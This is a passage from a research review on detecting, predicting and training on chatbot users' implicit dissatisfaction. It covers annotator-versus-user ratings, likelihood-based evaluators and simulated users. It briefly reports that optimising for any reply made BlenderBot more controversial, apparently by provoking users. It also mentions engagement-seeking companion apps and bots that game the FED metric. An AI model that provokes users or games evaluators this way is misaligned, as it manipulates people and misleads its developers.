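Users in the first group had also changed their style more from one message to the next. The similarity in style between the two messages, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.74 in the first group and 0.93 in the second. It was 0.49 for one user in the first group, who asked how to uninstall a program, got general advice, and wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". Some of the difference between the groups may come from message length, because the researchers averaged the style of the words in each message, and an average over a few words varies more.

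Dissatisfied users don't always change how they write. One participant asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and asked for "5 more". The participant had marked the list of ten as disappointing, but the anomaly detector missed this because the two requests were so alike. Someone who was enjoying the list could easily have written the same thing.

These comparisons are uncertain because each test set contained only about 44 dissatisfied messages. BERT-small's score using the bot's reply had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five random splits of the data.

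Including the previous message also showed no benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, where adding the bot's reply helped more. These datasets were tiny, with only six conversations in Spanish, so the difference may reflect chance more than language. For Japanese, the researchers collected 26 new conversations by the same procedure. One user told the bot that it had the wrong television programme: "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." Almost any annotator would call this a complaint or a correction, but the user hadn't marked the bot's reply as disappointing.

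All these scores leave out users who stopped responding. The researchers removed 50 of 157 English conversations because they ended right after the disappointing reply, which left no message for even a perfect detector to classify.

### Ratings of whole conversations

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, collected Alexa Prize conversations in which users talked to an Amazon socialbot and rated the whole conversation. An experienced annotator read each transcript, marked every reply as appropriate or not, and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. Software also scored the sentiment of each user utterance from its words and sound. The researchers averaged the turn-by-turn scores for each conversation and compared them with the users' and the annotator's ratings.

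| Average over the conversation | Correlation with annotators' ratings | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgement of the replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| User's sentiment | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.16 means the annotators' opinion of the replies accounts for less than 3% of the variation in users' ratings (0.16² = 0.026). Sentiment accounts for about 14%. A developer who checked the two measures only against annotators' ratings would think they were equally good.

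Ghazarian and colleagues suggest the gap exists because star ratings are noisy, annotators could reread the conversation while users had to remember it, and a transcript leaves out tone of voice. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because it would weaken both correlations in the right-hand column, and the one for sentiment is still much stronger.

Users' own reactions were a better guide to their ratings than an expert's opinion of the bot, which is encouraging for implicit feedback. But cheerful people may sound happy and give high ratings whatever the bot does, which would produce a correlation even if they weren't reacting to its replies. The sentiment scores also depended on audio. When the researchers tried text alone, the software counted "no" as negative even when it only answered a question.

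Human judges' ratings still differ from users' own, even when the judges can hear the users' tone of voice. In the study of speech sentiment in the Alexa Prize, Kim and colleagues at Amazon (not the group that surveyed ChatGPT users) had at least three annotators listen to each user utterance in 952 conversations. The annotators scored how satisfied the user sounded with Alexa, how positive they sounded in general, and how excited they sounded. They also guessed how satisfied the user was with the whole conversation. The table shows how well each measure matched the user's star rating.

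| Measure | Rank correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|
| Annotators' guess for the whole conversation | 0.22 |
| Average satisfaction over the utterances | 0.28 |
| Average positivity over the utterances | 0.26 |
| Average excitement over the utterances | 0.04 |

The annotators agreed fairly well on how satisfied individual utterances sounded (0.60, where 1 is perfect), so the low correlations don't mean their judgments were random. Averaging their utterance scores worked slightly better than asking them for an overall rating. Excitement was almost useless, probably because people get excited when angry as well as when happy.

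Software scores matched users' ratings less closely than the annotators' utterance scores did. On 6,308 other conversations, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.17 for the software's satisfaction scores and 0.19 for its positivity scores. Ghazarian and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' sentiment model and got 0.38. They studied a single bot, whereas Kim and colleagues sampled conversations with the competition's socialbots and left out any with fewer than five utterances, which may have removed some of the unhappiest users. A correlation measured on one sample is therefore a poor guide to how well the same software will do on another.

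### A detector tested against both

*Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, by Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein, tests a system called ConvSAT against both kinds of judgement. ConvSAT reads the latest exchange and the few before it, along with signs from the rest of the conversation, such as how often the topic has changed and how long the user pauses before speaking. The researchers argue that it needs this history because "I am done" can mean that the user is fed up with a failing bot or has happily finished with a subject.

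Two annotators read the transcripts and labelled 1,866 turns as satisfied or dissatisfied. ConvSAT matched their labels 79% of the time, compared with about 57% for always choosing the more common label. It correctly predicted whether users' own ratings were high or low for 73% of conversations, compared with about 60% for always choosing the more common rating.

This is weak evidence of another gap between annotators and users. The second test had only 93 conversations, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Judging a whole conversation is also a different task from judging a turn. The difference is smaller in balanced accuracy, at 78% against 75%.

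Users' ratings didn't always match their own comments either. To decide which ratings to count as satisfied, the researchers had an annotator read 20 spoken comments from users at each star level. The annotator judged 15% of the comments from five-star users to be dissatisfied, along with 40% from four-star users and 80% from users who gave three stars, the middle rating. Fewer than 1% of users left a comment, and those who did may have had more to complain about than the rest.

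### Annotators who agree with each other

Researchers often defend third-party labels by showing that the annotators agree. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement makes the labels more accurate. In their Chinese study, 51 users asked questions of their own choosing, and 25 people posing as the search system looked up the answers. Users rated each turn and the whole conversation on a five-point scale. Three outside annotators then read each conversation in a sample and tried to rate it as the user would have.

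The annotators' median rating matched the user's in 33% of conversations and 39% of turns. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Merging these two grades raised agreement to 62% of conversations and 68% of turns.

The annotators then reconsidered the cases they had disagreed on, read each other's ratings, and finally discussed the conversations as a group. Their agreement with each other about whole conversations rose from a kappa of −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.96, but their ratings still matched the user's in fewer than 40% of conversations.

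The majority vote among annotators often didn't match the user's own grade. When two annotators gave a conversation one grade and the third gave another, the user agreed with the majority 48% of the time and with the third annotator 37% of the time.

Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and the annotators' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Eight of these users found a reply too short and three found one too long. Outsiders can see a reply's length but not how much detail the user wanted. Other users objected to slow answers or an aggressive tone, and eight gave no reason.

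The researchers also tested how well turn ratings predict which of two conversations the same user preferred. The median of the user's own turn ratings identified the preferred conversation 86% of the time. The annotators' turn ratings did so 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model that combined the annotators' ratings with the length of the replies and when the user chose to continue or stop reached 70%. Combining turn ratings therefore works reasonably well, and most of the lost accuracy comes from using an outsider's ratings instead of the user's.

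Language models can now closely imitate outside judges, but the judges' ratings can be unrelated to whether a conversation achieved its purpose. *GAUGE* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out tasks, such as changing airline bookings, for simulated customers. Three people rated how satisfying 150 of the transcripts were, and two language models reproduced their ratings with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the people rated as satisfying, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The ratings were therefore unrelated to task success, but because the customers were simulated, the study couldn't test whether the ratings matched real users' opinions.

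In other studies, the human judges barely agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. Two annotators agreed on 47% of the pairs, with a kappa of only 0.19. Two language models agreed with the annotators more often, on 59% of judgements, partly because the models rarely called a tie. A model can therefore look as good as a human judge, or better, when human agreement is this low.

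### Complaints and dissatisfaction are different targets

A detector trained on annotators' labels learns which messages read like complaints. It can therefore miss dissatisfied users who don't voice a complaint and flag users who correct a bot without being unhappy with it.

Suppose 180 of 1,000 messages come from users who were disappointed by the previous reply. Annotators mark 100 messages as complaints, and 70 of these come from the disappointed users. The table shows how a detector would score if it copied the annotators perfectly.

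| | Against the annotators' labels | Against the users' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 70% |
| Recall | 100% | 39% |

More labels from the same annotators, or a better model trained on them, would not improve the right-hand column. The developer would need to ask some users how they felt, which would at least show how large the difference is.

How much the difference matters depends on what the detector is for. A bot that has named the wrong television programme should correct itself whether or not the user is upset, so a detector of complaints and corrections is enough. But a developer who wants to report how many users were dissatisfied can't simply count that detector's alarms, because in the example it raises 100, while 180 messages came from disappointed users.

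## Can a reply be scored before the user reacts?

A detector can detect a complaint only after the user has made it, when the chatbot has already sent the reply. A predictor is software that estimates the user's reaction beforehand, using only the conversation so far and the proposed reply. With these estimates, a chatbot could write several replies and send the one least likely to annoy the user.

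### Past reactions as labels

See and Manning trained a predictor on 315,072 exchanges with Chirpy Cardinal's neural model. Each exchange consists of the discussion so far, the bot's reply and the user's response. The predictor never sees the response, which serves only to produce the label. Training works as follows:

1. The nearest-neighbour detector scores the user's response for "any" dissatisfaction. This score, between 0 and 1, is the target.
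2. A version of DialoGPT-large, the language model that also supplied the detector's embeddings, reads the discussion and the bot's reply. It ends up with 1,280 numbers that summarise what it has read.
3. The predictor multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), turns the total *x* into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12.
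4. The training software adjusts the weights and the language model to reduce the squared difference between this value and the target.

A user mentioned a sick cat, the bot asked about a new cat, and the user said "what". If that reaction makes the target 1 and the predictor's output is 0.2, the squared error is 0.64. Another user might have answered the same question happily, which would make the target 0. The average squared error across similar exchanges is smallest when the output equals their average target, so an output of 0.2 is a forecast of the average reaction.

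The attraction of this method is that it needs no new human labels, because the detector labels every exchange.

### What the predictor learned

The predictor's output had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the detector's scores on exchanges not used in training. The correlation was 0.25 for a version trained on the discussion alone and 0.23 for one trained on the reply alone.

See and Manning also compared the predictor's output with an expert's labels for the control set of 100 random exchanges and found a correlation of 0.28. They conclude that the detector's mistakes are not the main limit on the predictor's performance. With only 100 exchanges, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.45.

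A rank correlation of 0.28 is better than it looks, because yes-or-no labels have so many ties that even a perfect ranking can't reach 1. If a share *p* of responses is labeled dissatisfied, the limit is √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), or roughly 0.55 when *p* is about 12%. A correlation of 0.28 then means that the predictor gives a higher score to an exchange labeled dissatisfied than to one labeled satisfied about 75% of the time.

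The predictor seems to do this mostly by recognising conversations that are already going badly. In the control set, its output correlated with whether the user had complained earlier (0.26) and whether the user's last words were unclear (0.21). Its correlation with errors in the bot's reply was effectively zero (0.022). See and Manning call this concerning but unsurprising, since an earlier complaint is easier for software to recognise than a mistake in reasoning.

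Another reason is that users were only slightly more likely to express dissatisfaction after a faulty reply than after a good one. The correlation between errors and users' actual reactions is roughly estimated at only about 0.10, so even a predictor that predicted every reaction correctly would detect errors poorly.

Some kinds of dissatisfaction were easier to predict than others. In samples enriched with 100 examples of each type, the correlation was 0.43 for criticism of the bot and 0.39 for offensive remarks, but only 0.21 for stop requests and 0.20 for requests to leave the topic. For complaints about repetition it was −0.04, no better than chance. These complaints were rare, and some probably concerned earlier parts of the conversation that were not in the predictor's input.

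### Choosing among twenty replies

See and Manning then tested whether the predictor could choose better replies. They had the neural model write 20 replies for each of 270 discussions in which the user had spoken clearly and hadn't already complained. For each discussion, one expert compared two replies, the one with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction and one picked at random from the other 19, without knowing which was which. If only one contained an error, the expert had to prefer the other. Otherwise the expert chose the one that responded better to the user and kept the conversation going.

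The expert preferred the predictor's choice in 125 cases (46.3%) and the random reply in 96 (35.6%), and had no preference in 49 (18.1%). This is odd for a predictor whose output had no correlation with errors. See and Manning suggest that the discussion normally dominates the output, but can't affect the choice when every candidate answers the same user. Suppose the predictor gives these scores:

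| | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| User is enjoying the chat | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| User has already complained | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The worse reply to the contented user scores lower than the better reply to the annoyed one. Across many conversations, differences between users would hide the small differences between replies. But a bot choosing between two replies to the same user would pick the better one for each user.

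The predictor relied heavily on the question at the end of the reply. Users were more often dissatisfied after "What happened?" or "What are you doing?" than after "Did you have fun?", and the predictor closely reproduced this pattern. Chirpy Cardinal often repeated the first two questions, so avoiding them may have reduced repetition, but it may also have made the bot more cheerful, which wouldn't always suit someone with bad news.

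The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Excluding ties, the predictor won 125 of 221 comparisons, or 57%. If both replies were equally likely to win, the predictor would win at least 125 comparisons about 3% of the time, which matches the reported p-value of 0.03. Also counting equally lopsided results against the predictor raises the p-value to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

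The random reply was also a weak baseline. In use, Chirpy Cardinal discarded repetitive replies and normally sent the longest remaining one that contained a question. See and Manning didn't compare the predictor with that rule, so their test doesn't show that the predictor would have improved the bot. They also didn't try the chosen replies on users.

### Sentiment as the label

Ghazarian and colleagues used a simpler label for their evaluator, which also scores a reply from the conversation so far. They added the sentiment of the user's next utterance, *s*, to a stop indicator, *e*:

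*q* = *s* + *e*

A reply's label is the sum of the user's sentiment, which runs from −3 to 3, and *e*, which is 1 if the user carries on and 0 if the user ends the conversation. If a user sounds annoyed (−1.97), the label is −0.97 if they keep talking and −1.97 if they leave. A friendly goodbye with a sentiment of 0.5 therefore produces the same label as a slightly negative remark (−0.5) from someone who stays.

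They trained BERT to predict this label on 6,215 Alexa Prize conversations. For comparison, they trained another version on 500 conversations in which an annotator had marked each reply as appropriate or not. The table shows the rank correlation between each evaluator's scores and human judgements of single replies. The test sets were 132 conversations with Alexa users, 87 with workers paid to probe the same bot, and 119 typed conversations with other chatbots. The five older metrics in the first row mostly score how relevant or engaging a reply is.

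| Evaluator | Alexa users | Paid testers | Typed chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five older metrics | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Trained on human labels | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Trained on sentiment | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Trained on sentiment and stops | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Human labels worked best on conversations like those in the training set, but labels from users' reactions carried over better to typed chat. This may be partly because the reaction labels covered twelve times as many conversations, though an evaluator trained on 40% of them did almost as well. The stop indicator helped on both sets of spoken conversations but made no real difference on typed ones.

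These results look much better than See and Manning's near-zero correlation with errors, but Ghazarian and colleagues' annotator saw complete conversations, so the user's reaction may have influenced their judgment of a reply. See and Manning hid the reaction from their expert, and their sample of 100 was too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.2.

Developers of text chatbots can't copy this method directly. The evaluator reads only text, but its sentiment labels came from software that also used the sound of the user's voice. Text-only sentiment analysis would distort the labels because it counts even a plain "no" as negative. If a bot asked "do you like horses?" and the user said no, the question would get a low label, and an evaluator trained on such labels might learn to penalise yes-or-no questions. A dissatisfaction detector would be a safer source of labels.

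The evaluator also missed errors. When one user asked how much Oprah Winfrey made, the bot answered $123. Both the sentiment-trained evaluator and FED, an older metric, gave this reply a high score.

### Imagining the complaint

FED needs no record of users' reactions. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, let the language model stand in for the user and calculate how likely it would be to respond with certain stock remarks. They wrote positive and negative remarks for each of 18 qualities, such as being interesting or relevant. The score for a quality is

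score = Σ log *P*(positive remark) − Σ log *P*(negative remark)

where *P* is the probability that the model would say exactly those words next. Suppose that after some reply the probability is one in a million for "Wow that is really interesting" and one in 20 million for "That's really boring". With natural logarithms, the score is log 20, or about 3. Had the probabilities been the other way round, it would have been −3.

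Crowd workers rated 124 conversations, some with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku and some between two people. FED's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.21 with their ratings of single replies and 0.44 with their ratings of whole conversations. These figures come from the best of four versions of DialoGPT, the one Mehri and Eskenazi had used to adjust the remarks. The other three reached 0.09 to 0.12 on single replies.

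FED did best on qualities that people comment on. The highest correlation was 0.52 for depth of discussion and 0.43 for interest, but only 0.12 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi explain that DialoGPT learned to converse from Reddit, where some posts are much more interesting than others, but people rarely point out self-contradictions. They also expected negative remarks to be more informative, because people are much more likely to say "That's not relevant" than to remark that a reply is relevant.

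De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, kept only five negative remarks, including "You're really confusing" and "What are you trying to say?", and switched to another language model, BlenderBot. Their method reached 0.51 for single replies and 0.69 for whole conversations, compared with 0.09 and 0.32 in an independent rerun of FED on the same conversations. The improvement is probably overstated, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose the model and the five remarks by how well they worked on those conversations.

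The published results cover every remark tested, so complaints can be compared with topic switches. For single replies, the correlation was 0.48 for the best complaint, "Not really relevant here", and 0.43 for "I want to talk about something else". An imagined request for a new topic was therefore nearly as informative as the best imagined complaint.

Surprisingly, most of the positive remarks were associated with lower ratings, as the complaints were. The more likely the model was to generate "I like you!" after a reply, the lower people rated that reply. This may be because a good reply gives the listener something specific to answer, which makes any stock remark less likely, whether kind or rude.

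If so, subtracting the likelihood of one kind of remark from that of the other should help, because it cancels out whatever makes stock remarks likely in general. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) supports this. It used Llama 3, a newer model, to compute the average log-probabilities of 30 positive and 30 negative remarks, then tested whether the difference between the two averages could identify the preferred reply in a pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

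| Method | Preferred reply identified |
|---|---|
| Positive remarks only | 54.7% |
| Negative remarks only | 57.5% |
| Difference between the two | 66.4% |
| Difference, after further training on written feedback | 71.0% |
| Best conventional scoring model | 76.3% |

The conventional model had learned from about a million comparisons, so 66.4% without any is a good result. The feedback used for further training came from evaluators rather than users, and GPT-3.5 rewrote it to sound like a user talking.

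The conversations the language model was trained on limit how realistic its imagined user can be. In Ghazarian and colleagues' data, FED's correlation was −0.02 for conversations with Alexa users and −0.04 for those with paid testers, while evaluators trained on real reactions did much better. In one typed conversation, the bot asked whether the user liked horses, the user said no, and the bot answered, "no, not really. you?" FED gave this reply its highest score. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that developers could game the metric by building a bot whose replies invite the stock praise.

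### Do simulated users react like real ones?

Current language models can simulate a user's whole response, and a detector could then check that response for complaints. This works only if simulated users complain about the same things as real ones.

For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu and colleagues summarised what the user wanted in each of about 1,000 real conversations with assistants, then had simulated users pursue the same goals with GPT-4o-mini. A language model then labelled the feedback in every user message. The table shows the share of feedback labels that would have to change for the simulated users to match the real ones.

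| Simulated user | Difference from real users |
|---|---|
| UserLM | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27–28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% |

The simulated users gave much more praise than real users and generally caused less friction. UserLM behaved most like real users, probably because its developers trained it on real users' messages. Those messages came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations, so the test may overstate how closely UserLM imitates real users.

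Part of the simulated users' extra praise may also have been deserved, because they talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to a variety of assistants. The figures are weak evidence about complaints. In the 90 conversations that the researchers checked by hand, the software had marked only 15 messages as explicit criticism, too few to measure its accuracy. The simulated users also had to send at least four messages, so none could give up after one bad reply.

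*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in customer-service tasks. All of them dealt with the same AI agent, so the differences between them didn't come from using different assistants. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. On an index of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

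Simulated users can also object too much. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Huang selected WildChat replies that clearly disagreed or agreed with an opinion the user had stated. A language model compared the real user's response with one that a simulator wrote for the same point in the conversation. The table shows how often real and simulated users doubted, disputed or rejected the reply.

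| Assistant's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user, and is right | 19% | 21% |
| Disagrees with the user, and is wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agrees with the user, and is right | 7% | 16% |
| Agrees with the user, and is wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas the simulator objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. The simulator objected even when the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken opinion that the simulator was supposed to share. A language model also judged who was right, so "wrong" partly means wrong by the standards of a model similar to the simulator.

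Such a simulator could be more useful than real users to a developer looking for errors, because real users don't object to most errors. But it would forecast complaints poorly, predicting many that real users would not make. Showing it examples of real users' responses made it object less often overall, but it still reacted the same way to agreement and disagreement. Two simulators based on Claude were more sensitive to disagreement, as real users are, but they objected far too often, in up to 50% of cases after the assistant disagreed.

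None of the simulators changed the subject, although real users did so in 6% to 10% of their responses. Huang thinks the prompt probably caused this. Developers who want to forecast topic switches would therefore have to check that their own prompt allows for them.

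## What happens when a chatbot is trained on these signals?

Users may write longer messages to a bot they like, but they may also write at length to one that has insulted them. This ambiguity matters little when researchers only count words in old conversations, but much more when software chooses replies to get the longest answer.

### Rewarding longer and happier answers

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several signals on BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public. The study used 3.1 million of the chatbot's replies from August 2022 to January 2023, along with users' responses. It labelled each reply good or bad by a simple rule, such as whether the user responded at all or wrote at least 20 words. Other rules required the user's response to have at least five words and a positive or joyful tone, as judged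 by existing classifiers.

For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the bot's reply alone. They left BlenderBot itself unchanged. It wrote 20 candidate replies, and the software picked the one the classifier scored highest.

Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage the usual reply won. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for the behaviours in the other columns, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

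| What counted as a good reply | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual replies | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User responds | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes 20 words or more | +12 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User writes 5 words or more | +5 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
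| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing the reply most likely to get any response didn't make the bot better, and it made controversial replies more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that the software favoured replies that provoked users into responding again. Companion apps that try to keep users talking when they say goodbye exploit the same weakness. The signal is also crude, because the bot's last reply in every conversation counts as bad however good it was.

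Aiming for long answers produced the largest lead but also increased the number of unfriendly replies. Aiming for joyful answers did almost as well and halved the number of controversial replies. Each percentage is based on 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is an increase from 18 to 25, which could be chance. The drop in controversial replies, from 34 to 17, is less likely to be chance.

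All six rules made the bot seek information more often, probably because asking a question is an easy way to get an answer. See and Manning's predictor also relied heavily on the question at the end of a reply.

A chatbot that gives fewer controversial replies isn't always better. Pang and colleagues warn that a bot might avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or a user's misfortune. Someone whose parent has just died is unlikely to write a joyful message, however well the bot responds.

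When the researchers left out new replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead rose from 12 to 15.9 points for long answers and from 9.5 to 16.8 for joyful ones. But leaving out only the new replies' failures would improve almost any method's results.

Signals that covered the rest of the conversation didn't work. Pang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how many more messages or words the user would write, but accuracy stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single reply seems to be a poor predictor of how long a conversation will last.

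### How much of the improvement comes from users?

Researchers who work on assistants usually train the model itself instead of choosing among its replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three language models on 8,448 examples that their detector had classified as containing user praise for the assistant. A human annotator compared each trained model's answers with those of its original version and preferred the trained model in 69% to 81.5% of pairs.

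The untrained versions were easy to beat because they had learned to continue text but not to answer users, so almost any examples of chat would have helped. The researchers checked this by training their largest model on the same number of random chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat the untrained version 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised replies. With two other automatic judges, the difference was four and six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any conversations at all, and only a little from using replies that users had praised.

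Liu and colleagues trained models on both praised and criticised replies, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Mistral, the base model Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also used, generally improved. Vicuna, which was already a chatbot, barely changed on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part tasks. It got worse on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users.

Criticised replies can also serve as examples of what to avoid. In *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the training data came from WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled using the criteria from SPUR. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. After a short warm-up on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied the user, training works in rounds:

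1. The software takes a reply that dissatisfied a user and marks it as rejected.
2. The current model reads the conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new reply, which the software marks as chosen.
3. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.
4. The improved model writes new replies for the next round.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

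loss = −log σ(β × [log(*P*(chosen) / *P*₀(chosen)) − log(*P*(rejected) / *P*₀(rejected))])

*P* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it. σ is the sigmoid function, and β scales the difference in square brackets. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

After two rounds of training on all the conversations with dissatisfied users, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusting for answer length reduces that gain to 3.0 points, so much of it may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

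Wang, Li and colleagues compared this with SPIN, a method that treats replies that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own replies as rejected. Two rounds of SPIN lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. They suggest that a fixed set of satisfying replies becomes outdated as the model changes. A simpler explanation is that the satisfying replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, so SPIN trained a newer model to prefer answers worse than its own.

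DRIFT may benefit from the same difference, because it teaches the model to prefer its own replies to an older model's failures. It also worked about as well without feedback from real users. On a collection in which GPT-4 had scored the replies, the 7-billion-parameter model gained up to 2.3 points on WildBench and a larger model gained 4.2, compared with best gains of 3.0 and 3.3 from real dissatisfaction. Real complaints are an easy source of bad examples, but these results don't show that they work better than a language model's scores.

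### Learning from what the complaint says

Users who complain often explain how to improve the reply, but a simple good or bad label discards this information. To keep it, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the original reply and the complaint, and had it write a better reply. They then trained smaller models to give this reply to the original request. For comparison, they trained other models on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing only the request.

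The table shows scores after training on 20,000 conversations that contained complaints. Higher is better.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
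| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. If training pairs the request for a pasta recipe with the vegan version the user asked for later, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who never wanted them.

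Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint without writing a new reply. Their method, called self-distillation, compares how likely the model finds each word of a reply before and after it has seen the user's response. In their example, the user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", gets "YES, water is wet", and objects, "I said YES or NO only." Training then has four steps:

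1. The software records the probability that the model gives to each word or punctuation mark in the reply.
2. It adds the user's objection to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide.
3. Without generating anything new, it calculates the probability of each part of the same reply again.
4. It trains the model to make the parts whose probability rose more likely, and the parts whose probability fell less likely, when the objection isn't there.

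The size of each change depends on

*A* = log *P*(word, given the conversation and the user's response) − log *P*(word, given the conversation alone)

Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.77 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The values of *A* are about 0.1 and −3.0, so training leaves "YES" almost unchanged but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would also have penalized the correct answer.

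The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They repeated the training with 14,000 random conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
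| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and training on conversations rich in feedback worked better than training on random ones. Results varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Training it to imitate the old replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains don't come from copying those replies.

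The method doesn't need a detector to decide which messages are feedback. In one example, the assistant writes an email and the user then asks, "What is 27\*4?" Adding that question to the prompt hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, unrelated responses sometimes made the original reply slightly more likely. The method therefore tends to treat a change of subject as neutral or slightly positive, whereas See and Manning count a request to change the subject as dissatisfaction.

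Self-distillation still doesn't distinguish a correction that applies to everyone from one user's preference. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this by splitting each message into separate points and having the model sort them into three groups:

- **Fix:** something that every good answer to the original request needs, such as a correct date
- **Spec:** a preference that fits the request but isn't essential, such as an analogy with a kitchen
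- **Null:** nothing to learn for the original request, such as an unrelated request for a poem

A vegan version of the recipe would be a Spec. The method trains two small sets of extra weights, one for each useful group. The first learns the Fix points by self-distillation, so they become part of the model's normal behaviour. The second is trained to take the request and the finished answer and either leave the answer alone or suggest an improvement. If it suggests one, the model revises its answer once.

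After training on 15,000 real examples, a model with 14 billion parameters gained about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Putting the Spec points into the model's normal behaviour lowered the first two scores by about two points each, which supports keeping the two separate. Leaving out training examples of when not to change an answer did more harm, lowering the IFEval score by 12 points, to well below its level before training.

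Real users' feedback was much less useful than simulated feedback. A language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, well founded and possible to act on. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Methods that do well with simulated users may therefore learn less from real conversations.

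### What silence hides

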